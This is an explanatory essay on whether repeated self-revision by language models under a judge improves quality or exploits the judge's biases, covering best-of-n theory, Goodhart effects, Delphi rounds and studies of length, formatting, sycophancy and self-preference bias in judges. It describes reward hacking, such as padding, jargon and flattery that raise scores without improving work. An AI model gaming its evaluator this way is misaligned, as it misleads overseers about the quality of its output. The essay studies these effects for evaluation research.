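# Does repeated self-revision by a language model converge on quality or on the judge's quirks?

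## Revision loops, judges and Delphi rounds

In a revision loop, a language model writes a draft, a judge or critic gives feedback, and the model revises the draft and sends it back for another round. Suppose a user asks for a 300-word answer to a medical question. The judge gives the first draft 6 out of 10 and comments that the opening is vague and that the answer never mentions when to call a doctor. After five rounds of revision, the score may have risen from 6 to 9. That rise can mean the answer got better, that it suits the judge better, or some of each.

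Such loops are common. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that users asked ChatGPT for some kind of refinement in about 10% of 159,134 queries. Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers the loop as a product feature. According to its *Define outcomes*, the user writes a rubric (a list of criteria), and a separate grader checks the work against it and returns the failures to the model. The loop ends when the work passes or after a set number of rounds (three by default, twenty at most). In *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic recommends the feature for jobs that need exhaustive coverage and for subjective ones, such as writing advertising copy that matches a brand's voice.

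In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe a run that produced a research brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for the chargers' electricity fees and cited a news article where the rubric required a company's official financial filing. The second draft cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator, and the grader rejected that too. The third draft passed. They point out that with a lenient grader, the same loop stops early and keeps the bad version.

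### What the judge can be

A judge is whatever scores or compares the outputs in a loop. It can be a group of human raters, a language model with written instructions (often the same model that does the writing), or a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers with a single number. Language models do most of the judging because they are cheap and fast, and strong ones agree with people fairly often. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement of over 80% with human preferences on general chat tasks. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel, so consistent scores don't show that a judge is accurate.

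A judge is fixed if its model, instructions and inputs follow the same rule in every round. A fixed judge may still be noisy, because language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same text when asked twice, as *CDRRM* (2026) notes. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared two otherwise identical judges in an essay-editing loop. One received earlier drafts along with the current one, while the other received each essay alone. Both are fixed, since neither rule changed between rounds, but the first can score an essay partly on the earlier drafts.

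A judge is no longer constant if someone rewrites its rubric after the model finds a flaw in it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) distinguishes an unchanged scorer, where only the model adapts, from a repaired one, where the model and the scorer keep changing in response to each other.

The prompting method comes from *Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues. One model drafts, writes feedback on its own draft and revises, with all earlier drafts and feedback kept in its prompt. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. On seven tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains shrank quickly. On a task of making code run faster, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 with the first revision, but only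 to 28.8 by the third. Later results were more mixed. Lee and colleagues found that most 2025 models barely improved over five turns when they had to find their own faults, though the large ones fixed nearly everything once told which checklist items they had missed.

### Three things that can converge

People who say that a loop "converges" may mean that the text stops changing, that the judge's score stops rising, or that quality stops rising.

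The text is the easiest of these to measure. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, use edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. The text is at a fixed point if another round leaves it unchanged. Models often keep making tiny edits, such as moving commas, so Wu and colleagues also accept an approximate fixed point, where the edit distance stays under 2% and the word count changes by less than 3% for two revisions in a row.

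The earlier example of a 300-word answer can show how the three can differ. In this version, the answer tells a patient how to take a tablet whose correct dose is 5 mg once a day. The answer is about 1,800 characters long, so 2% of it is 36 characters.

- Suppose that in round four the model changes "50 mg" to "5 mg", and in round five "twice a day" to "once a day". That is four characters of editing, and by the approximate measure the text has stopped changing. But the answer has gone from dangerous to correct, and a judge that checks doses has raised its score both times.
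- Now suppose that the judge does not check doses and awards 10 out of 10 in round two. The score has nowhere left to go. The model keeps rewording whole paragraphs, and corrects the dose along the way.
- Or suppose that the dose was right from the start and the patient needs nothing more. Each round adds another reassuring sentence and the score creeps from 7 to 9, while the answer is no more use to the patient than the first draft.

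An exact fixed point is a stricter form of convergence, in which revision leaves the text unchanged. The text then cannot improve, and its score can change only through noise or because the judge's input also includes the revision history. Revision can reach a fixed point at any level of quality, including a poor one.

In real runs too, revision can change a prompt's wording or raise a judge's acceptance rate without improving the system's work. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-4o revise its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation, for 101 versions. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long, and about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version, but the revisions made no measurable difference to how the model behaved. In a case that Wahi reports, a change to a prompt raised the share of a system's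 explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had adopted the judge's vocabulary. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change.

### Quality and quirks

Telling when quality stops rising requires evidence that the loop did not optimise. From here on, "quality" means what the judge score is meant to measure, as estimated from that evidence. For a sum or a historical date, the evidence is the known answer. For a program, it can be a set of tests that the model never saw. For an essay, it is usually an independent rating, from people or models that took no part in the loop. All of these are estimates, and Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent check measures instead of assuming it is always right.

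For their essay experiment, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators who had a humanities degree or were teaching a humanities subject, and gave them the same rubric as the judge. Three annotators graded each essay. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay, so none could reward a draft for being the latest.

A quirk is a feature that the judge rewards beyond what it adds to quality. Researchers can find one by holding quality fixed and varying the feature. This is easy in mathematics, because a correct solution stays correct when padded. For each question, *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. If a reward model scores the two correct answers differently, the extra words account for the difference. The aim is a judge whose preference for length does not lead it to prefer a wrong answer, not one that is indifferent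 to length everywhere. Audits of judges have found other quirks, including a preference for the judge's own writing.

The definition is harder to apply outside mathematics, because readers sometimes do want the feature. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers and some ask for them. The same difficulty arises in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where the output that the researchers had built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. They then generated new outputs to reverse the length difference, but this did not isolate a bias either, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count can alter quality in other ways.

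Tone is no easier. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that its answers were shorter and less engaging, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). OpenAI responded with a version that used phrases like "good question" more often, and told the press that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The complaints came from the people reading the answers, so they can't be dismissed as a faulty judge's errors.

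Experiments suggest that people like warmth only up to a point, but that point differs between studies. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses, ranging from critical to gushing, to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings rose as the responses became more supportive, then fell once they turned sycophantic. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) were less put off by sycophancy, rating the most sycophantic persona 4.47 for respect and an objective one 3.66.

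In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more, but they were less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in a study with a hypothetical chat and 10% in one with a live chat.

So a judge's preference for length or warmth isn't necessarily a quirk. Readers would also give a longer answer some extra credit, and only what the judge gives beyond that counts as a quirk. Human ratings don't settle every case either, because the answer can depend on the loop's purpose. The sycophantic advice was good work if the loop is meant to please its readers, but if it is meant to help them mend a quarrel, the raters had a quirk of their own.

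### Delphi rounds

People were revising their answers under formal feedback long before language models existed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to get better forecasts out of groups of experts, and named it after the Greek oracle. Medicine has been its biggest user since the 1980s. The procedure has four steps, which Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tried out on groups of students:

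1. Each panellist answers a questionnaire anonymously. A typical question of Dalkey's was how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers. Dalkey's gave the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, and the two quartiles, between which the middle half of the answers lie.
3. The panellists compare their own answers with the summary and either keep or change them.
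4. After the last revision, the organisers compute a group answer, for instance the median of the final answers. Nobody has to agree to it, and a wide spread of opinion may remain.

A Delphi round is one cycle of answer, summary and possible revision, and the organisers can repeat the summary and revision as often as they like. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, put the usual range at two to seven rounds and consider two or three generally sufficient. A panel stops when the answers are stable, it reaches consensus or it has completed the planned number of rounds. If it goes on longer, some panellists drop out, and some dissenters change their answers just to get to the end. Such changes are a form of conformity, which is movement toward the group's answer because it is the group's, whether or not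 it is right. Panels use anonymity to reduce conformity and the influence of whoever talks the most.

Delphi is a useful comparison because it also consists of repeated revision under feedback, and many of its questions have known answers. Dalkey chose almanac facts for this reason. His students did not know the figures but could make informed guesses, and he could look up the answers. He could therefore measure separately whether a panel's estimates converged and whether they became more accurate. More often than not they did both, but he noted that convergence would be a poor result if it led away from the correct answer. Many present-day panels, such as those that draft clinical guidelines, work on questions that cannot be checked this way, so their organisers can observe only the agreement.

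In a revision loop, a judge scores a single text and the model revises it to try to raise the score. Nobody scores the panellists in a Delphi round. They see only the others' answers and sometimes the reasons for them. A loop also usually has one author revising open-ended writing, while a Delphi panel usually produces numbers or ratings from many people who started with different information.

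## Theory: when a rising judge score also means rising quality

Whether a revision loop raises quality along with the judge's score depends on what else goes into the score, which we can write as a sum:

judge score = quality + bias + noise

A judge's scoring error consists of noise, which changes each time the judge scores the same text, and bias, which stays the same. Suppose an essay deserves a 5, and a judge scores it three times, giving it 6, 7 and 8. The variation among the scores is noise, and averaging more scores would reduce its effect. The average is 7, and the two extra points are bias, which averaging doesn't remove. A quirk is a bias that grows with some feature of the text, such as its length.

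### Constant bias and length bias

If the judge adds two points to every draft, the drafts keep their order, so a loop that always keeps the higher-scoring version makes the same choices it would make with an unbiased judge. Wahi uses this case to show that a judge can be badly miscalibrated and still harmless. The exception is a loop that stops at a pass mark. If the mark is 8, this judge accepts a draft worth 6, which is the lenient-grader problem Nowicki and Bhat described.

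To mislead the loop's choices, a bias has to differ between the drafts that the loop compares. Length is the simplest example. Suppose an answer has a best length of s∗ words, and quality falls off on either side of it:

Q = −(c/2)(s − s∗)²

Here s is the actual number of words and c sets how steeply quality drops. Quality is zero at the best length and negative everywhere else, so Q counts the points lost. Now let the judge add b points for every word. Leaving noise aside, its score is

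S = −(c/2)(s − s∗)² + bs

The loop keeps lengthening the answer as long as another word raises S. The slope of S is b − c(s − s∗), and it reaches zero at

s = s∗ + b/c

The loop therefore settles at b/c words past the best length, where Q is (c/2)(b/c)² = b²/(2c) below its maximum.

Suppose s∗ = 300 words, c = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, so the judge adds a point for every hundred words. The loop settles at 400 words, 100 too many, which lowers quality by half a point. The score is still half a point higher than it was at 300 words, because the extra hundred words add one point of bias. At 400 words, one more word would lower quality by 0.01 points and add 0.01 points of bias, so neither lengthening nor shortening the text would raise the score.

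The text, the score and the quality have all converged here, on a compromise between the task and the judge's quirk. Whether the loop has helped depends on the length of the first draft. A 100-word draft starts 2 points below the best possible answer and ends half a point below it, a gain of 1.5 points. A 200-word draft improves until it reaches 300 words, then gets worse, and ends with the same quality it started with. A 300-word draft only gets worse. The final shortfall in quality also grows with the square of the judge's bias. If the judge added 0.02 points per word, the answer would grow to 500 words and end 2 points below the best possible.

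*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model might come to favor long answers. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality in the training data, and the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

### An invented example, round by round

In the length example, the text eventually stops growing because each extra word carries a larger penalty than the one before. Some quirks may have no such increasing penalty, and a hypothetical example shows the difference.

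A draft starts with a quality of 5 and a score of 5. In each round, the model can either make a real improvement or add padding. Real improvements raise both quality and score, by 1 point the first time, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, because the model fixes the worst faults first. Padding always raises the score by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.1, so it adds 0.4 to the bias. The loop picks whichever edit raises the score more, and the scale has no upper limit.

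The first two rounds make real improvements and raise quality to 6.5. In round three, the next real improvement would add only 0.25, so the loop pads instead. It keeps padding in every later round, although that improvement remains available. Quality falls by 0.1 a round and is back to 5.0 by round 17, when the judge's score is 11.0.

Now suppose that padding's bonus and the quality it removes both halve each time the model uses it. Padding still wins round three, but more padding would then add only 0.15 to the judge's score, so in round four the model goes back to the real improvement worth 0.25. From there the two kinds of edit alternate. The model eventually makes all the real improvements, which add 2 points of quality, while the padding removes 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, or 0.2 in total. Quality settles at 6.8, against a possible 7.0.

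| Round | Score, constant padding | Quality, constant padding | Score, shrinking padding | Quality, shrinking padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 7.05 | 6.65 |
| 17 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 7.59 | 6.80 |

The two loops are identical through round three, and in round four their scores differ by only 0.05. Someone watching the scores would have little warning that one loop is about to lose all its gains in quality. The limit on rounds also matters much more in that loop. Stopping after three rounds, the default in Anthropic's product feature, would leave its quality at 6.4, while running the maximum of twenty would lower it to 4.7, worse than the first draft.

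### Best-of-n

Most of the exact results concern a simpler procedure called best-of-n. The model writes n drafts independently from the same prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest judge score. Increasing n selects more strongly for a high score, much as adding revision rounds does, but the drafts don't depend on one another, which makes the mathematics manageable.

Noise alone usually makes best-of-n less effective but not harmful. Suppose quality and the judge's noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. With a perfect judge, the best of 16 drafts would average 1.77 points better than a single draft. With the noisy judge, the winner's score averages 2.50 points above the mean, but half of that is noise, so its quality averages only 1.25 points above the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after the economist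 Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Its example is choosing basketball players by height alone. The paper uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where strong selection leads to unusual outputs for which the score no longer correlates with the goal.

The bell curve matters in that calculation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the score as the goal plus an independent error, but varies the shape of the error. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. Large errors are more common with exponential errors, and if the goal also has a maximum, selecting harder for high scores eventually stops helping. With power-law errors, where huge errors are more common still, the correlation among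 the top scorers can turn negative, and selecting harder then lowers quality.

They offer a rough rule for such thick-tailed errors. If score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, keeping the best of 16 drafts, roughly the top 6%, requires about 0.998.

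A judge's real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop that assumption and measure the judge's error only by its average square over the drafts the model ordinarily writes. A small average error gives little protection when n is large, because best-of-n is then more likely to select one of the rare drafts on which the judge is most wrong. They prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical size. On a set of grade-school maths problems, they found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell, although the reward model's scores stayed high. They also prove a limit on what any selection method can guarantee, and the best possible guarantee weakens as the judge's error grows and as good answers become rarer in the model's ordinary output.

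### How far best-of-n moves the model

Researchers often express the pressure on a model as the KL divergence of its current output distribution from its starting one. This is the average, over outputs the current model produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the current model than under the starting model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. The formula takes three steps:

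1. Rank all possible drafts by judge score, and let u be a draft's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere.
2. The best of n drafts lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and this is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes a draft at that position.
3. The logarithm of nuⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n−1) log u. For the winning draft, log u averages −1/n, which gives log n − (n−1)/n.

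With n = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. Since e^1.84 ≈ 6.3, a typical winner is about six times as likely under best-of-16 as under the original model. The bound grows slowly, to 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the judge prefers. However large n is, best-of-n can at most produce the preferred output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when each output is very improbable and n is modest. The first condition fits essays better than yes-or-no answers, since a model rarely writes the same essay twice.

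Ties also keep the true KL divergence down. A language-model judge that scores in whole numbers may give its top score to many drafts, and best-of-n then has to pick among them at random. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the limit for a finite pool of equally likely drafts. If 20 drafts out of 100 share the top score, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61, however large n is. Coarse scoring thus limits how far best-of-n can exploit the judge, but it also doesn't distinguish the best of those 20 drafts from the worst.

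### How quality can change as n grows

None of this settles what happens to quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take up that question under the following assumptions:

- The n drafts are independent draws from one unchanging model.
- The judge is fixed and never gives two different drafts the same score, so that every draft has a definite position u in the ranking.
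- True quality has a lower and an upper limit.
- More pressure shifts probability toward higher-ranked drafts in a regular way. The density nuⁿ⁻¹ meets this condition.

Their theorem states that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which leaves four possible curves. Quality can rise throughout, as it does when the judge ranks drafts correctly on average. It can rise and then fall, which is the overoptimisation curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured. It can fall and then rise if the judge is wrong about ordinary drafts but right about the very best ones. It can also fall throughout if the judge ranks worse drafts above better ones.

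As an example of the second curve, suppose that a draft's quality equals its position in the judge's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, except that the top 5% of drafts are tricks with a quality of 0. A single draft has an expected quality of 0.45, and the highest-ranked of four has 0.62. The highest-ranked of 16 has 0.39, worse than a single draft, because more than half the time at least one of the 16 is a trick and ranks first.

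The theorem is stated too broadly, though. It allows quality to vary in any way along the judge's ranking, and it fails for some patterns. Suppose quality is 1 for drafts between the 50th and 70th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Expected quality then changes direction twice as the number of drafts grows, going from 0.20 for one draft to 0.24 for the best of two, 0.02 for the best of 16 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000.

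A proof in *Whether or Where?* (2026) points to the missing condition. The theorem holds if average quality switches between rising and falling at most once along the judge's ranking. This is because best-of-n depends on the judge only through the average quality at each position in that ranking, and increasing n can smooth out changes of direction in that curve but can't add any. The condition is plausible for a judge that is sound up to some point and exploitable beyond it, but it depends on the particular judge, so someone has to check it.

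If quality has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, can estimate the n that reaches it. It starts with a sample of drafts that have both a judge score and a rating of true quality. It ranks the drafts by judge score, then solves for the n at which further selection stops adding expected quality. In the example with 5% tricks, that n is 3.9, which rounds to 4. The method requires the true ratings only once, for calibration, but it can't find the peak from judge scores alone because those scores rise both before and after it.

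The experiments used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were corrupted. Each reward model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell, the peak could be found. When the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best setting was to ignore the small model's scores.

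### Why distance does not rank the danger

KL divergence is not a reliable measure of risk, because a model that has barely moved may still have moved toward outputs the judge overrates. In a small example from Wahi, a model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the judge overrates the second by one point. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, at a KL divergence of 0.280. The overrated output becomes less likely, so average overrating drops from 0.33 to 0.15. Another method can shift them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. That is about a twentieth as large, but average overrating rises to 0.40 because the overrated output becomes more likely.

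Quality is constant in that example, so none is lost. In a larger example, Wahi gives a model five possible outputs with an average quality of 0.31 and compares two flawed judges. The first overrates two rare outputs. Under this judge, best-of-n raises quality to a peak of 0.68, at n = 8 and a KL divergence of 1.11, before driving it down toward 0.10. The second overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. Under this judge, quality falls to 0.18 at n = 2 and then toward zero, while the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69. The second judge produces a worse result with less divergence because the output it overrates was already common.

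The KL divergence d limits how much worse the judge's overrating can get. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average overrating can change by at most M√(d/2). For d = 0.013, this gives a useful limit of 0.08M. At the best-of-16 bound of d = 1.84, the limit is 0.96M, which is almost no reassurance because the change can't exceed M anyway.

If there is no limit on the size of the judge's errors, a model's score can rise without any gain in quality, even when the model stays very close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training in which a penalty keeps the model close to that point. It proves that if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero and be no better than it was at the start. The model can do this by very rarely producing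 outputs that the judge enormously overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit.

The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed overall, though they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. A bounded score rules out the extreme case, because a judge that marks out of 10 can still be wrong about a draft, but by no more than 10 points.

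### When each draft depends on the last

Some of these results also apply to a revision loop. A constant bias is harmless in any procedure that only compares scores. The length result holds if the model can adjust length in small steps, because the derivation doesn't assume independent drafts. Wahi's limit on overrating applies to the final drafts of any process, if someone can calculate their KL divergence from the original model.

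The best-of-n bound does not carry over to a revision loop. Best-of-16 returns one of 16 fresh attempts, but each round of a loop builds on the last, so 16 rounds can end with a text that the model would almost never write in one attempt. If a loop draws several candidates per round and keeps the best, the bound does apply within each round, relative to what the model would write given the current draft. But Wahi warns against adding up the per-round figures to get the distance from the original model, since KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality.

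In a revision loop, quality can also change direction more than once. In Khalaf and colleagues' setting, the model never changes, so the average quality at each point in the judge's ranking stays the same as n grows. In a revision loop, the model responds to the latest draft, so what it can write next changes from round to round. In the invented example with shrinking padding, quality from round two on runs 6.5, 6.4, 6.65, 6.6, 6.725. Someone who stopped at the first fall would keep the 6.5 draft and miss the later gains. A stopping point calibrated on independent drafts therefore can't simply be reused as a number of rounds.

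*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure partway between the two. The model writes answers one at a time, and every answer that scores above a threshold goes into the prompt for the next. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of writers, some concise and some elaborate. Several answers in one style in the prompt make the model more likely to continue in that style.

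Suppose a model uses one style in a tenth of its drafts, and only that style ever produces the best answer, one time in a hundred. Independent drafts then find the best answer about once in a thousand tries. Once the prompt has established that style, the rate rises to about one in a hundred. Yu and colleagues prove that filtering which drafts stay in the prompt can beat independent drafts, but they measure success by the same score used to filter. If the judge overrates elaborate answers, the prompt fills up with them and the model becomes likelier to write another. With independent drafts, the same bias would affect only which draft wins.

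*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) also offers a theory, for loops that revise a single draft. In its setup, a model translates ordinary arguments into a formal language. A proof checker tests whether the logic holds, and language-model judges test whether the translation keeps the original meaning. A new draft replaces the old one if it passes every test, gets further with the proof checker, or fixes something the judges had flagged without adding a new fault.

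If the tests always give the same verdict on the same item, the loop provably replaces its draft only finitely many times. The result from the proof checker never gets worse, even if the judges are noisy. But the translation can still drift away from the argument it was supposed to express, because progress with the proof checker overrides the judges' warnings. So the text and one of the scores can both converge while the meaning gets worse.

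Their loop stops as soon as a draft passes every test, so a correct first draft can end up wrong only if some test wrongly rejects it. The share of problems on which a correct first draft ends up wrong therefore cannot exceed the share on which the tests reject a correct first draft. In a loop like this, a judge that is too harsh can be as damaging as one that is too lenient, because each wrong rejection sends a good draft back for an unnecessary revision.

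## What judges reward besides quality

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for judges' quirks using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features that language models tend to overuse. They also showed the pairs to people.

The five features are length, structure (bulleted or numbered lists), jargon, vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones) and sycophancy. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophantic version opens by telling the user that they are absolutely right to ask.

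To make a pair, GPT-4o writes an ordinary answer, rewrites it to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The judge compares only the two rewrites. If it compared a rewrite with the original, it might prefer one because of a side effect of rewriting, such as smoother grammar.

Three people judged each pair, and each feature had 100 pairs. For vagueness, the three were the researchers, because the questions were technical. The model judges were four reward models trained on the same public preference data, plus GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have replaced.

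The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. The three general-purpose models especially favored flattery, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people split about evenly.

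Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people choosing at random would average about 75%. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. For those two features, how often judges and people chose each kind of answer overall is better evidence than their disagreements on individual pairs.

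### Where the biases come from, and a partial cure

The training data probably explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The annotators may have had good reasons, since an answer full of technical terms may also be the more expert one. But when the content was roughly the same, people mostly rejected jargon, while the reward models did not distinguish jargon from expertise. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

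Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases away. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original verdict. After further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes, in percentage points, varied a lot by feature:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models choose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
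| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The reward models had chosen lists and flattery no more often than people did, so training them against those features overcorrected. Correcting a reward model therefore requires knowing how often people prefer a feature, as well as how often the model chooses it.

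### Length and formatting in newer judges

Stronger judges seem less likely to reward empty words. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, assembled answers from true and false statements and gave some of them extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, preferred the elaborated version in every pair with equal content. The researchers also used judges' pairwise verdicts to rank sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct. With GPT-4o-mini and four other cheap judges, only 50–80% of the fully correct answers ranked in the top five. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of them did, but GPT-5.1 judged only three sets and Opus 4.8 only one.

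Formatting may influence judges more than length does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models, mostly from 2025, compare the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When answers were expanded to nearly three times their length, the same measure of preference for the longer version ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time. This human sample is very small, and the result fits poorly with the finding that people like lists about as much as reward models do.

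In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. This doesn't contradict the result on empty words, because the study didn't hold content fixed and a longer medical answer may well be more complete. Doctors' ratings could help show whether the longer answers were better, but the physician review is unfinished.

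### Judges and their own writing

A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If a judge ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fifth on average, the judge's bias is three places.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, although the answers carried no names. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, which suggests that judges respond to something in the text itself.

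Judges may reward familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of downloadable models, with no judge assessing its own output. Each family's text still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the preference disappeared on a task without stylistic cues when judges did not know the author. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

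Some apparent favouritism is ignorance, since a model that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell them apart. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference, all on older models, remained statistically significant. The same doubt applies to the medical rankings, because a model that has a fact about a drug wrong will repeat the error in its answer and then rate that answer well, while better-informed judges mark it down.

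In a revision loop, it matters why a judge favors its own writing. If one model writes every draft, a fixed bonus for its own work doesn't change how the drafts rank, but a preference for predictable text can, because revision can make a text more predictable. If the writer and the judge share a false belief, nothing in the loop pushes toward correcting it.

### Length-controlled scoring

AlpacaEval, an automatic test, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could sway the results. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A common remedy is to subtract the effect of length from the scores afterwards.

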